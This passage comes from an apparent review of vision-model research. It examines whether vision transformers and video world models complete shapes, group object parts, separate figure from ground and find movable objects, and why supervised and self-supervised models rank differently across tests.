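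These pictures suggest a hypothesis but do little to confirm it. A ViT-Base has 144 attention heads, and someone who looks through enough of them will probably find one whose activations resemble a triangle. The misaligned discs are a useful control, but the paper doesn't report how many heads show the effect or how often they do so on new figures. Finding a triangle in the activations also doesn't show that the model uses it. The researchers describe the link between Gestalt effects and sensitivity to global structure as correlational.

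### Changing only the distant parts

In *Learning Perceptual Rules in a Fragmented Visual World*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested whether an MAE completes a shape just by extending whatever lies next to the gap, without using the rest of the figure. They kept everything near the gap identical and changed only the distant parts.

In one experiment, researchers showed the model dots arranged in mirror symmetry, with one dot hidden. When they moved the hidden dot's mirror partner up or down by 6 or 12 pixels, the dot the model drew moved too. The drawn dot became fainter when they removed the partner or disturbed the symmetry of the other dots. In another experiment, they hid one segment of a contour, left its two neighbours alone and rotated five segments further away. The model drew a clear segment when the distant ones were aligned and often a blurred one when they weren't.

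The model did not always depend on the whole figure. It still filled a gap in an irregular outline after the researchers opened several more gaps elsewhere, and the strength of the completion had no simple relationship to the number of gaps. The evidence for all three effects consists of example reconstructions, without averages over many figures. But each example shows the model's actual output, unlike a picture of activations from a chosen head, and because the surroundings were identical, the neighbouring pixels alone cannot explain the effects.

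### Retraining on scrambled images

If models learn these tendencies from photographs, training them on different pictures should change the tendencies. Li, Lin and colleagues further trained two copies of a pretrained MAE, one on 100,000 natural images and the other on scrambled versions of the same images, called texforms. Texforms keep much of the texture and some coarse form but break up the structure of objects.

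The researchers then tested both copies on 20 Kanizsa squares with straight, inward-curving or outward-curving sides. They measured how well the edges in the reconstruction matched the intended ones with the boundary F1 score,

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

P is the share of drawn edge pixels that lie within two pixels of an intended edge, and R is the share of intended edge pixels that have a drawn edge within two pixels. A model with P = 0.6 and R = 0.45 would score about 0.51. The copy trained on natural images scored 0.52 on average, and the copy trained on texforms scored 0.26. The texform copy also drew much fainter edges (0.043 against 0.152 on a measure of contrast).

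Another test examined whether the model follows nearby evidence or the overall shape when the two conflict. The model saw a cross with one arm hidden. It could continue the straight edge on either side of the gap, leaving the cross without that arm, or it could draw an arm to match the opposite one. The test repeated this choice with a second figure, a circle with lobes. The table shows the squared error between the model's drawing and each solution, averaged over 72 versions of each figure. A lower error means the drawing was closer to that solution.

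| Figure | Model | Error against local continuation | Error against symmetry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross | Original MAE | 0.224 | 0.050 |
| Cross | Further training on natural images | 0.269 | 0.073 |
| Cross | Further training on texforms | 0.007 | 0.247 |
| Lobed circle | Original MAE | 0.074 | 0.050 |
| Lobed circle | Further training on natural images | 0.062 | 0.067 |
| Lobed circle | Further training on texforms | 0.022 | 0.122 |

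On the cross, the first two models usually restored the arm, and the model trained on texforms almost never did. On the lobed circle, the original preference for symmetry was weak, and further training on natural images was enough to remove it. As with the cross, training on texforms produced a clear preference for local continuation.

This is good evidence that the structure of the training pictures affects completion, because the two copies began with identical weights and were trained on matched images. It's less clear what the second copy lost. Where the arm should be, continuing the nearby image mostly produces background, so a model that had become less likely to draw anything in a gap would get the same result. The faint edges on the Kanizsa squares fit that explanation. But the texform model still recovered the sides of a straight-sided Kanizsa square, which requires drawing edges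 where none are visible.

Each kind of training was also run only once, so the reported variation is between figures, not between training runs. Both copies started from a model that already completed shapes, so the experiment shows how training can weaken this tendency but not how it first develops.

### Heads that follow curves

The same question arises for object binding, because Li, Salehi and colleagues had shown that a probe can often detect whether two patches belong to one object, but not which cues that information comes from. In *I Walk the Line*, Tartaglini and Lepori (2026) tested whether continuity is one of them. They drew two identical blobs of the same colour, 5 to 12 pixels apart, and trained the same type of probe to detect whether two patches lay on the same blob. They then tested the probe on new blobs, some scrambled by rotating or swapping patches so that the outline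 was no longer a continuous curve.

Across seven vision transformers, the probe was right 90% to 99% of the time on intact blobs and 81% to 87% of the time on scrambled ones. Guessing would give about 50%, so most of the probe's success didn't depend on an unbroken outline, and much of it probably came from nearness. Continuity may account for the 6 to 12 point drop on scrambled blobs, but the probe was trained only on intact blobs and might have done worse on any unfamiliar pattern.

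MAE scored highest on intact blobs, at 99.0%, yet Li, Salehi and colleagues' probe could recover almost nothing from it about objects in photographs. Plain blobs on a plain background are far easier to separate, but the contrast also shows how much the assessment of a model can depend on the test images.

To find where a model detects continuity, Tartaglini and Lepori rotated a patch on a blob's edge so that it no longer lined up with its neighbours. For each attention head, they divided how strongly the neighbours attended to the patch before the rotation by how strongly they attended to it afterwards. A ratio of 8 means that the neighbours attended eight times as strongly when the patch completed the curve. All seven models had heads with high ratios, mostly in the first four layers. The ratios for blobs, open curves and photographed objects agreed fairly well, with an average correlation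 of 0.66, so these heads don't respond only to the blobs used to find them.

The researchers then replaced the outputs of the five most sensitive heads with their average outputs, which removes whatever those heads contribute about a particular image. In at least one layer of every model, this reduced the probe's accuracy more on intact blobs than on scrambled ones. The difference was often larger than when the researchers did the same to randomly chosen heads in the same layers.

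The main comparison uses the layer with the largest difference in each model. With up to twelve layers to choose from, some difference in the expected direction is likely by chance, so it matters that the result holds often rather than always. Tartaglini and Lepori call the results of the removals "positive, but somewhat preliminary". They measured the effect only on a probe, so the model itself may not use the information that the continuity heads help to produce.

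### A head that favours convex shapes

In *Locating and Editing Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers*, Arnold and Gröbner (2026) measured what BEiT predicted for a hidden part of a shape. They showed it 10,000 images of a dart, a triangle with a notch cut into one side, and hid the notch. BEiT could predict dark patches there, which would turn the dart into a convex triangle, or light patches, which would preserve the notch. It reliably favoured the triangle.

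A transformer's layers add their outputs to a running total, so researchers can calculate how much each head pushes the final prediction either way. The total stayed near zero through most of the network and moved towards the triangle only in the last layer. But one early head pushed slightly and consistently in that direction. When Arnold and Gröbner reduced this head's output to 30% of its normal strength, the predictions shifted, and BEiT drew the notch.

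This directly shows that the head influences the completion, but it doesn't establish that the head favours convexity. The dark shape borders the notch on two of its three sides, so a tendency to fill a gap with the colour that mostly surrounds it would also produce a triangle. Arnold and Gröbner tried several heads, each at strengths from −2 to 2 in steps of 0.1, and present the combination that worked. They don't report how the change affects BEiT's reconstruction of other pictures. They studied a single model and acknowledge that their findings may not apply to others. A useful check would be to apply the same setting to new figures in which the convex completion is light and most of the surroundings are dark.

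Li, Lin and colleagues guarded against one of these problems by ranking the 128 heads in their MAE's decoder on 24 contour images and testing the ranking on 40 others. Removing the top 32 heads raised the error from 0.056 to 0.081, about as much as breaking the contour's alignment did (0.082). They don't report removing random heads for these contours, so the increase could still reflect worse reconstruction in general.

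They also found little evidence that the same heads support different kinds of completion. None of the 16 heads that mattered most for continuing a contour was among the top 16 for placing the edges of Kanizsa squares accurately. If this holds in other models, finding a head that matters for one illusion will not explain how a model groups things generally.

### Tests that a model could fail

Biscione and colleagues argue that claims about human-like vision need severe tests, ones a claim would probably fail if it were false. A well-chosen picture of a head's activations is not a severe test, because researchers can keep looking until they find one. Moving a distant dot without changing the area around the gap is a more demanding test, because a model that only extended nearby edges would draw the same thing every time. It is also more demanding to test whether a probe trained on photographs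 can find random shapes of varying size, and to compare its results with those of simple rules.

In tests of 15 networks, most completed hidden shapes and overestimated the size of the lower of two equal, stacked arcs, as people do in the Jastrow illusion. But some exaggerated this effect enormously, and nearly all failed to reproduce the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads make equal lines look unequal. The results for each network come from the layer that showed the largest effect, and some of the similarities to people did not hold under closer analysis.

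People notice a change in the relation between an object's parts more readily than an equally large shift that preserves the relation. For example, if a short bar is attached to a pole just above the pole's middle, people more readily notice the bar moving down past the middle than moving up by the same distance. The networks did not show this difference. They were also much less accurate than people on three sets of altered images that people name correctly more than 90% of the time.

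The relation test seems to conflict with the anagrams, where some models used the arrangement of parts very successfully. The two studies tested different sets of models, and anagram scores varied so much that 15 networks may not be representative. A model could also learn the typical arrangement of a wolf or an elephant without being sensitive to relations between parts in shapes it has never seen. Giving the relation test to the models that did best on anagrams would help distinguish between these explanations.

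## Objects defined by what moves together

Another way to define an object is by what moves together, so a segment is correct if it moves as one piece when something pushes it. This definition doesn't depend on the object's name or on visual properties such as texture, convexity and continuity. It turns Spelke's notion of an object into a test for vision models.

By this standard, the logo on a bottle and the bottle's shadow are not objects, although Segment Anything (SAM) outlines both. COCO outlines a pizza separately from its plate, although pushing the plate also moves the pizza. EntitySeg, a photo dataset with more exhaustive outlines, comes closer to this standard, but Venkatesh and colleagues point out that it still includes walls, streets and fixed shelves.

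### Poking a photograph

A model trained on video can predict what would happen if someone pushed the mug in a photograph. Bear, Feigelis and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying (Machine) Vision via Counterfactual World Modeling*, trained a network on pairs of video frames. The network received all of the first frame and 1% of the patches of the second, and had to fill in the rest. Because the first frame already shows what everything looks like, the few patches from the second mainly add information about how things have moved.

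To find a mug's outline, the researchers copied one patch of the mug to a slightly different position in an otherwise blank second frame. The network then filled in the rest of that frame. The researchers counted the pixels that moved with the patch as part of the mug.

This network makes only one prediction, even when several outcomes are possible. If someone's hand moves, the rest of the body may stay still or move with it, and the network outputs a blurred average of the two. Venkatesh and colleagues therefore built SpelkeNet, which has 7 billion weights and learned from about 7,000 hours of video. It predicts optical flow, the displacement of each part of an image from one frame to the next. It generates the motion of one patch at a time, based on the motions it has already generated, much as a language model generates text word by word. Repeated runs can therefore produce different but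 coherent outcomes.

The researchers give SpelkeNet a photograph, a signal that the camera is still, and an arrow at one point. The arrow is the virtual poke, and the model fills in the motion everywhere else. They repeat this with eight arrows in different directions and three runs for each, then compute a score for every location u:

s(u) = (1/R) Σᵣ f⁽ʳ⁾ · E⁽ʳ⁾(u).

R is the number of arrows, f⁽ʳ⁾ is one arrow, and E⁽ʳ⁾(u) is the average motion predicted at u after that poke. The dot product multiplies the horizontal parts of the two motions, multiplies the vertical parts, and adds the two products.

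Suppose one arrow pokes the mug's handle 10 pixels to the right, (10, 0), and another pokes it 10 pixels to the left, (−10, 0). The rim moves 8 pixels in the direction of the poke each time, so its products are 80 and 80, which average to a score of 80. A cat in the background walks 5 pixels to the right in both predictions, so its products are 50 and −50, which average to a score of 0. Averaging over directions removes motion unrelated to the poke. Otsu's method, a standard procedure, then picks the threshold that best divides the scores into a high group and a low group, and the high group is the segment.

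### SpelkeBench and the comparison with SAM

To test SpelkeNet, its developers made a benchmark called SpelkeBench. They removed the outlines of background regions and immovable things from EntitySeg, then selected about 500 images in which every remaining outline fitted Spelke's definition. They also outlined objects by hand in about 50 images from Open X-Embodiment, a collection of robot recordings.

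Each model received a point on an object and had to return the object's mask. In the table, overlap is the average intersection over union between the returned mask and the annotated one. Recall is the share of objects whose masks overlapped by more than a threshold, averaged over thresholds from 50% to 99%.

| Model | Overlap | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| SpelkeNet | 68.1% | 54.1% |
| SAM 2 | 62.3% | 48.2% |
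| DINO (ViT-Base) | 49.9% | 27.1% |
| DINOv2 (ViT-Large) | 49.3% | 25.2% |
| Counterfactual world model | 48.1% | 32.7% |

The models made different kinds of mistakes. SAM 2 often returned only the design printed on a bottle or an area of a person's skin, instead of the whole bottle or person. The DINO models tended to merge objects of the same kind, and the counterfactual world model merged neighbouring objects.

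Venkatesh, Kotar and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Object Understanding with a Physically Controllable World Model*, report the same scores for a closely related model, PSI, so their paper is not an independent replication. The paper also reports that the lead over SAM 2 was 5.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.8 to 7.7). This lead depended on averaging over several pokes, since a single poke gave an overlap of 58.7%, lower than SAM 2's.

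SAM 2 may have found the movable objects despite its lower score. It returns several masks for one point, and the researchers used the one with the highest confidence score. On average, this mask was better than one chosen at random (62.3% against 59.0%), but it could still cover only the logo on a bottle when another mask covered the whole bottle.

Results from tests without point prompts support this explanation. SAM 2 divided each image into masks, and a program matched these to the annotated objects. The average overlap was 68%, compared with 57% for SpelkeNet on the same task. But only 11% of SAM 2's masks matched an annotated object, compared with 35% of SpelkeNet's. SAM 2 evidently outlines most movable things, but also many regions that cannot move separately, and its confidence only weakly distinguishes the two. SpelkeNet's advantage over SAM 2 is in selecting the level of detail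 at which things move.

These comparisons all used SAM 2, so the results may not apply to its successor, SAM 3.

### Doors, trees, hands and water

Defining objects by what moves together doesn't always settle what counts as one object, because the answer often depends on how the object is pushed. Pushing a closed laptop across a desk moves all of it, but pushing down on the lid of an open one moves only the lid. The laptop can therefore count as one object or two, much as people sometimes outline a whole mug and sometimes its handle. PSI can represent the laptop either way. On a benchmark of jointed objects, its segments overlapped with the correct moving parts by 41.0%, compared with 28.7% for the next best model.

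Bear and colleagues propose replacing all-or-nothing segments with a measure of how often two points would move together across many situations. A hand and a forearm would score high, and a hand and a foot would score lower. This measure suits bodies well, but someone still has to choose the situations and decide how high two points must score to count as part of the same object.

The choice of situations also matters for doors and trees. A door swings when pushed but stays attached to the wall. A hand can move a twig, a storm can move the whole crown, and an excavator can move the tree. Bear and colleagues define a Spelke object as stuff that moves together "during commonplace physical interactions", and SpelkeBench leaves out kitchen sinks. Both decisions make sense, but they depend on what people ordinarily do and how strong they are, so the standard is less independent of human categories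 than it first appears.

The standard works badly for liquids. Water in a glass moves with the glass, but a push on the surface of a lake spreads outwards, and no portion of the water stays together. The splash that Williams and colleagues' participants disagreed about would also have no correct outline. Cloth is an intermediate case. SpelkeNet's predicted motion often stays close to the poke, so the method may return only part of a tablecloth.

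The loaded plate raises a different problem, because moving the plate moves the pizza, but moving the pizza doesn't move the plate. Venkatesh and colleagues write that a robot clearing a table should treat a plate and its contents as a unit, but a napkin on the plate as independent. Yet the napkin would move with the plate just as the food would. When SpelkeNet's developers poked the bottom of a stack, the segment included everything resting on it.

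Bear and colleagues expect this problem to get worse as models of physics become more accurate, because moving one object often does move the one next to it. They had some success adding a second patch that the network must keep still, so that an upper object moves while the one below it stays in place. *World Modeling with Probabilistic Structure Integration* (2025) recommends unlikely motions, such as lifting a car into the air, because they override what the model has learned about how things usually move.

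Recording the direction of influence would help more. Venkatesh and colleagues' 2026 paper does this in a method for dismantling stacks. For each pair of objects, PSI gives the probability that one moves if the other does, in each direction. If moving the plate is likely to move the pizza, but moving the pizza is unlikely to move the plate, the plate supports the pizza. If moving either one is likely to move the other, as with a mug and its handle, the two are probably parts of one thing. However, the researchers use these probabilities only after finding the objects. To find all the objects in an image, they use a symmetrical measure of shared motion, which discards the direction of influence.

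### Annotators instead of pushes

Most of the outlines in SpelkeBench come from annotators who marked regions in photographs. The researchers then judged which of these regions could move, without physically testing any of them. A high score therefore means that a model agrees with people's beliefs about what would move. Those beliefs are surely right for mugs and chairs, but the researchers also kept only images in which every outline fitted the definition, which probably removed many of the difficult cases.

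3DEditBench comes closer to testing real motion. It has 100 photographs, each with an image of the correct result after an object has moved or turned. Venkatesh and colleagues gave the same image editor masks from either SpelkeNet or SAM, then measured how much the edited object overlapped with its correct position. With the best editor, the overlap was 77.6% for SpelkeNet's masks and 63.3% for SAM's. SpelkeNet's masks also did better with three other editors. The robot recordings in Open X-Embodiment could provide a still more direct test, since they show what moved when a robot arm touched something. SpelkeNet's training videos include recordings from this collection, so the test would need recordings that were not used in training.

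### Teaching a still-image model with motion

SpelkeNet needs many runs to find one object. In *Object Concepts Emerge from Motion*, Li, Wang and colleagues instead used motion to train an encoder, a network that turns a single still image into embeddings. They trained it on 7,163 hours of video, about two thirds of it filmed from cars.

A program estimated the optical flow in each video. It then joined neighbouring pixels whose motions differed by no more than 1.5 pixels, discarded tiny regions and treated the largest region as background. This gave rough object masks for 195 million frames. The encoder learned from pairs of pixels with embeddings zᵢ and zⱼ. For two pixels in the same foreground mask, training minimised ‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖², which pulls the embeddings together. For two pixels in different regions, it minimised max(1 − ‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖, 0)², which pushes the embeddings apart until the distance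 between them is at least 1. Training excluded pairs of background pixels because the background might contain objects that the program had missed.

Edges in the flow tend to follow the edges of objects for two reasons. An object that moves by itself has a different motion from its surroundings. And when the camera moves, near things shift more in the image than distant ones. If the camera moves sideways by a distance t, a stationary point at depth D shifts by

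f · t / D

pixels, where f is the camera's focal length measured in pixels. Suppose f is 1,000 and the camera moves 0.1 metres. A parked car 5 metres away shifts by 20 pixels, and a wall 20 metres away by 5. The difference of 15 pixels makes a clear edge. If the wall is only 20 centimetres behind the car, it shifts by 19.2 pixels. The difference is then below the program's limit of 1.5, so the car and the wall merge.

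A camera that only rotates produces no such edge, because the shift then doesn't depend on depth. An object's outline can also have a gap where it touches the ground, because the object and the ground are at the same depth there. Li, Wang and colleagues add that blur, fast motion, weak texture and changes of shape can spoil the estimated flow. They describe motion edges as a practical but inexact guide to object edges.

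To recover objects with incomplete edges, they trained a second network to propose whole masks from the encoder's embeddings. They kept a proposal if at least 40% of its border and at most 5% of its interior lay on flow edges. This raised the number of usable frames to 421 million.

These masks only loosely match what would move together if pushed. A parked car, a lamp post and a rooted tree can all get a mask because they stand in front of something more distant. The encoder therefore learns partly from motion and partly from differences in depth, and depth can reveal things that no ordinary push would move.

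The researchers also compared their motion masks with SAM 2's masks in 200 frames. Matching masks overlapped by 81.6% on average, but only 54% of frames contained any match. The motion masks covered 16.6% of the foreground that SAM 2 had marked. Motion thus gives fairly accurate outlines for a small share of the things in a scene.

### Do DINOv3 and CLIP see only categories?

Li, Wang and colleagues claim that DINOv3 and CLIP mostly represent categories, while their motion-trained encoder distinguishes individual objects. Their direct evidence is pictures of the embeddings. In one comparison, they reduced each model's embeddings to a few main directions and displayed these as colours. This display can miss information about individual objects if a model stores it in weaker directions, and a probe by Li, Salehi and colleagues did find such information in DINOv2. The similarity maps that show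 the motion-trained encoder separating neighbouring objects come from a few example scenes.

The numerical tests are indirect. The researchers used the embeddings for four tasks: estimating depth, detecting objects in three dimensions, predicting which parts of space are occupied, and planning a car's path. Among the large models, the motion-trained encoder was slightly better than DINOv3 at estimating depth, with an average error of 4.2% against 4.4%. DINOv3 did clearly better at detection (56.4 against 52.9) and slightly better at the other two tasks. Detection is the task that most obviously requires telling neighbouring cars apart. Among the smallest models compared, however, the motion-trained encoder did better than DINOv3 at detection (50.8 against 47.2). None of the four comparisons included CLIP.

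The claim fits other evidence that DINO models confuse things of the same kind, such as the same-class deficit that Singal measured. But these experiments don't show that training on motion removes the confusion. Applying Singal's test to the motion-trained encoder would show whether it does.

A model may not need to learn from motion to do fairly well on objects defined by motion. In *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026) trained a network like Bear and colleagues' on 868 hours of video, mostly from cameras that young children wore on their heads. When poked, the larger version of their network reached an overlap of 50.0% on SpelkeBench. A DINOv3 model trained on the same videos, but only on single frames, reached 48.4% using similarities between patches. The comparison somewhat favours DINOv3, because the researchers chose its best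 layer and threshold on the benchmark itself. Even so, the small gap suggests that movable things usually also look like units, so a model can find many of them without having learned how they move.

### Having a concept or being able to compute it

To get a mask from virtual pokes, a program pokes the model several times, compares the predicted motions and applies a threshold. It doesn't read the mask directly from the model's embeddings. The model might have a unit for the mug, or it might only contain information from which the program can compute one. In the second case, the model would be like a person who hasn't memorized how many windows their home has but can work it out by imagining each room.

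Aw and colleagues' results make this difference measurable, because they obtained masks from the same networks both by using pokes and by grouping patches with similar embeddings.

| Model | Overlap with pokes | Overlap with similarities |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on varied video, 1 billion weights | 61.0% | 38.5% |
| Trained on varied video, 170 million weights | 52.2% | 38.3% |
| Trained on children's video, 1 billion weights | 50.0% | 41.4% |
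| Trained on children's video, 170 million weights | 49.6% | 41.7% |
| DINOv3 (ViT-Large) | – | 48.4% |

With pokes, the largest gap is more than 22 points, and the best network comes close to SAM 2's 62.2% in the same tests. That network looks much worse than DINOv3 when judged by embedding similarities alone. Coarse patches don't explain this, because DINOv3 reached 56.8% with the same number of patches when the researchers gave it larger images. Comparing only embeddings would therefore have seriously underestimated what this network can predict about objects.

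Like affinity maps, pokes involve no training on human outlines, which a probe can learn from. They also don't produce good masks from every network. Aw and colleagues trained another version with the same total amount of information, split equally between the two frames. Its embeddings were about as good when compared by similarity, but pokes worked far less well.

Pokes also test whether the network uses the grouping. The network's task is to predict the next frame, and moving one patch of the mug changes its predictions for the mug's other patches but not for the plate. In this sense, the network treats the mug as a unit when making predictions.

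However, the network could produce the same mask without representing the mug as a unit. Information about motion might spread from each patch to its neighbours until it reached an edge, much as attention seems to spread through an object in the two-dot task.

The program also contributes part of the concept, the rule that things moving together form one object. The network never applies this rule. Aw and colleagues regard the program as part of their model, and suggest that evolution may have given infants similar built-in procedures, while infants learn from experience how things move. That is a reasonable hypothesis about infants, but the trained network doesn't carry out the eight pokes unless someone runs the program.

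An intervention could help show whether the network itself represents an object as a unit. Researchers would look for a component that all patches of one mug share before any poke and that differs in a second, identical mug beside it. They would then replace that component in one patch of the second mug with the first mug's version and poke the first mug. If the patch moved with the first mug, the network would be using a stored marker of which object each patch belongs to. If the motion still stopped at the first mug's edge, that component would not determine which patches move together.

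## Why studies disagree about supervised and self-supervised training

Whether supervised or self-supervised models see objects more as people do seems to depend on the test. When Li, Salehi and colleagues probed models for whether two patches belong to the same object, the masked autoencoder MAE did worse than a supervised transformer. In Adeli and colleagues' two-dot task, it did clearly better. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* reports that masked models did better overall when probes had to find the figure by its shape. But *More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, 2026) compared the mistakes that people and 15 image encoders make in naming black silhouettes, and the mistakes of the masked models BEiT and MAE were the least like people's.

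| Test | Supervised | MAE | DINOv2 | Baseline | Layer | Model size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same-object probe, accuracy | 84.2% | 76.3% | 90.2% | 72.6% | Best | Large |
| Two-dot task, accuracy | 70.6–72.2% | 80.7% | 89.0% | 50% | Last | Base |
| Figure and ground with textures replaced, accuracy | 85.8–94.0% | 95.9% | 93.3% | 79.8% | Best | Base |
| Silhouettes, error consistency with people | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.44 | 0 | Output | Base |

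The baselines are the scores a program would get by always answering "different", by guessing, by using only a patch's position, or by sharing errors with people only as often as chance predicts. All the models in the table are vision transformers, but the rows differ in many ways besides the training target. Any of these differences might explain why the ranking of MAE and the supervised models reverses between rows.

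### Best layer or last layer

The two-dot scores come from each model's last layer, which would put supervised models at a disadvantage if they lose information about patches late in processing. Adeli and colleagues adjusted only the last block of each supervised model to copy DINOv3's patch similarities, and the models' grouping improved. This suggests that the models do lose information late, since much of what they needed had probably already reached that block. However, a transformer block contains self-attention and could have learned some grouping by itself. Applying the two-dot readout to every layer of the unaltered models would be a more direct test.

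The choice of layer doesn't explain MAE's poor result with the same-object probe. The supervised model's accuracy peaked 39% of the way through the network, but Li, Salehi and colleagues found that its accuracy was largely constant across layers, while MAE's stayed near the baseline throughout, so the supervised model would have outperformed MAE at almost any layer. Two separate results therefore still need explaining: why supervised models do badly in the two-dot task, and why the same-object probe performs so poorly on MAE.

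### Readouts and cropped pictures

The same-object probe multiplies the numbers in two embeddings, while Adeli and colleagues' readout is a small network that receives the two embeddings side by side. On MAE, the probe gained 3.7 points over its baseline and the readout gained 30.7. Singal's probe, which also used products, was barely better than chance on MAE even with equal numbers of same-object and different-object pairs. MAE might store the grouping in a form that products recover poorly. But Tartaglini and Lepori used the same kind of probe on pairs of plain blobs, and it did far better than chance on every model they tested, including MAE. None of these studies checked this by applying both readouts to the same photographs.

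The two-dot result depends less on the readout. Adeli and colleagues' object-centricity score uses only cosine similarity, without a trained readout, and MAE also scored higher than the supervised models on it.

How the researchers prepared the pictures may matter too. In the same-object test, DINOv2 processed each photograph whole, as a grid of 37 by 37 patches. To give CLIP the same grid, Li, Salehi and colleagues enlarged the photographs and cut them into crops of the size CLIP normally takes. If they did the same for MAE and the supervised model, each crop held 14 by 14 patches, about a seventh of the picture, and most pairs of patches lay in different crops. Patches in different crops can't exchange information, and position numbers start again in each crop, so two distant patches can have the same number.

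Cropping would hurt both models, but perhaps not equally. Engstler and colleagues found that MAE's clusters tend to divide a picture by location, so MAE could lose more when positions become misleading. Researchers could easily test this hypothesis by cropping the two-dot photographs in the same way and checking whether MAE's lead disappears.

### Model size and data

The same-object probe used large transformers, while the two-dot task used the smaller ViT-Base, and size can change which model does better. In the figure-ground test with surrounded shapes, MAE beat the supervised model DeiT III at the Base size (95.0% to 94.3%) but lost to it at the Large size (93.1% to 94.0%). That shift is far smaller than the reversal in the table, where MAE goes from 8 points behind to at least 8 points ahead. Same-object accuracy also varied by only 3.5 points across four sizes of DINOv2.

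The amount of training data explains even less of MAE's lead in the two-dot task. MAE trained on the standard ImageNet. The supervised transformer that also trained on the larger ImageNet scored only 1.6 points higher than the one that didn't, and both scored well below MAE.

### Two models with the same labels

DeiT III is a recipe for training vision transformers on labels, with its own settings and random changes to the training pictures. The figure-ground study compared it with AugReg, an improved version of the original supervised recipe. The versions tested were both trained on the larger ImageNet and then on the standard one, so they had the same training target and nearly the same data.

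| Figure and ground with textures replaced | Base | Large |
|---|---|---|
| AugReg (supervised) | 89.8% | 90.9% |
| DeiT III (supervised) | 94.0% | 94.6% |
| MAE | 95.9% | 94.7% |

AugReg and DeiT III both train networks to classify images, but their scores differed by about 4 points. The difference between DeiT III and MAE, which has a different training target, was 1.9 points at one model size and 0.1 at the other. DeiT III also had the highest score of all 25 models on ordinary photographs, at 98.2%. A researcher who used AugReg as the only classification recipe would have concluded that classification teaches a network much less about figure and ground than masked modelling does.

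The advantage of masked models is also less clear because only two of the eight, the MAE models, were trained on pictures alone. The four BEiT and BEiT-3 models were further trained on human labels, and the other two were trained to predict the features of CLIP, which was itself trained with text. When textures were replaced, the MAE models ranked ninth and fifteenth out of 25. After correcting for multiple comparisons, the study found that masked models did significantly better than classifiers on this test (p = 0.03) but did not differ significantly from DINO models or models trained on text. The six classifiers also came from only three recipes, so the sample is effectively smaller than six.

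A better training recipe doesn't bring supervised models level with self-supervised ones on every test. Adeli and colleagues trained their supervised transformers with DeiT III, and these still scored 8 to 10 points below MAE in the two-dot task. The recipe therefore seems to affect how much information about objects can be found in the best layer more than how much remains in the last.

### Kinds or individuals

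The two tests of grouping also measure somewhat different things. The same-object pairs come from ADE20K, where large regions such as walls, floors and sky supply most of the random pairs. A probe can separate many of these regions by kind, which favours a model trained to name things. Li, Salehi and colleagues themselves suggest that labels helped the supervised model in this way. The two-dot task uses overlapping objects and matched distances, so neither large regions nor the distance between the dots reveals the answer.

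If this explains the conflict, MAE should match the supervised model in the same-object test when both patches come from objects of the same kind, such as two chairs. Engstler and colleagues' clustering results lend some support to this, since MAE beat DINO on photographs with repeated objects. Neither the same-object study nor the two-dot study reports separate results for objects of the same kind.

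MAE's score of 80.7% with matched distances shows that its embeddings contain a good deal of usable information about objects in photographs. The same-object probe evidently missed much of this information, whether because of the product form, the crops or the choice of pairs.

### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

To isolate the effect of the training target, researchers would train networks of the same design and size on the same photographs, with the same random changes to the pictures and the same amount of computation. They would repeat each training run from several random starts, because a single run can't show how much the results vary by chance. Every network would process whole pictures at the same resolution. They would test every layer, choose the best one using separate images, and include at least one readout not trained on human outlines. Half of the different-object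 pairs would show two objects of the same kind, at the same distances as the same-object pairs.

None of these studies does all of this. Li, Lin and colleagues continued training one MAE on natural or scrambled pictures, so they varied the pictures but kept the target the same. Comparing a network before and after training on labels comes closer to isolating the effect of the target, because the design and earlier training are the same.

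### Scrambled layouts and fine-tuning

Li, Wen and colleagues made such a comparison with the Distorted Spatial Relationship Testbench (DiSRT). Each trial contains a photograph and two scrambled versions of it. A program makes each scrambled version by adjusting random noise until a pretrained network detects the same local features in the same combinations as in the photograph, regardless of where they are. The result has similar textures but a jumbled layout. The task is to pick the odd one out, which is the original photograph.

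A model's answer is the picture whose final embedding is, on average, least similar to the other two. Suppose the original has similarities of 0.6 and 0.5 to the two scrambled versions, which have a similarity of 0.8 to each other. The average similarity is 0.55 for the original, and 0.70 and 0.65 for the scrambled versions, so the model's answer is the original, which is correct. If a model's embeddings reflected only texture, all three pictures would be about equally similar, and the model would be right about a third of the time.

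Thirty-two people provided 16,800 trials for comparison. They saw the three pictures for 800 milliseconds, had another 1,200 milliseconds to answer, and received no feedback. To stop them from simply looking for the intact photograph, the experimenters added occasional trials with an intact photograph, its mirror image and a scrambled picture. The scrambled picture was the right answer in these trials, which did not count towards the results.

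Most supervised models did worse than people. MAE and CLIP did much better, and some versions exceeded the human score. DINOv2 scored well below both, although it has the highest score on the same-object test and the second highest, after DINOv3, on the two-dot task. Transformers had no general advantage over convolutional networks, and a ConvNeXt trained with masked modelling did far better than a supervised one.

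When MAE and CLIP models were trained further to classify ImageNet photographs, their scores fell in every case shown. In a large CLIP transformer, most of the drop was in the last few layers. Transformers trained on labels from the start also did worse in later layers, with their attention heads' scores falling progressively from almost 100% in early layers. DeiT III showed the same trend, but MAE's scores hardly declined with depth.

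Information about layout may survive fine-tuning even if the final embedding obscures it. Li, Wen and colleagues took a ConvNeXt trained first by masked modelling and then by classification. At several layers, they kept only the strongest 20 to 30% of each feature's responses across the picture and set the rest to zero. This raised its score from 69.8% to 94.6%. The same method raised the score of a purely supervised ConvNeXt from 62.1% to 88.1%. They apparently did not retrain either network, so the weights must still have carried much of this information. However, they used different settings for different blocks of the first network, and they don't report how they chose those settings or how the change affected classification.

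These scores may overstate how well models perceive layout. Scrambling a picture properly takes about 100 steps of adjustment, but the researchers used only 10 to save time. The textures may therefore match imperfectly, and a network could find the original by detecting leftover noise. That would help explain why early layers scored nearly perfectly. Those scores are surprising because figure-ground probes on early layers performed around chance once the pictures controlled for simpler cues. The test also can't distinguish sensitivity to layout from recognising that only one picture contains a familiar object.

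The drop after fine-tuning is harder to dismiss, because any leftover noise was the same before and after. Still, the drop doesn't show that classification has to destroy this information. Adeli and colleagues' altered models got better at grouping while training on both ImageNet labels and DINOv3's similarities. Training on labels alone seems to do little to preserve spatial structure in a network's last layers, but adding a second training target can help preserve it.

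### Counting shared mistakes

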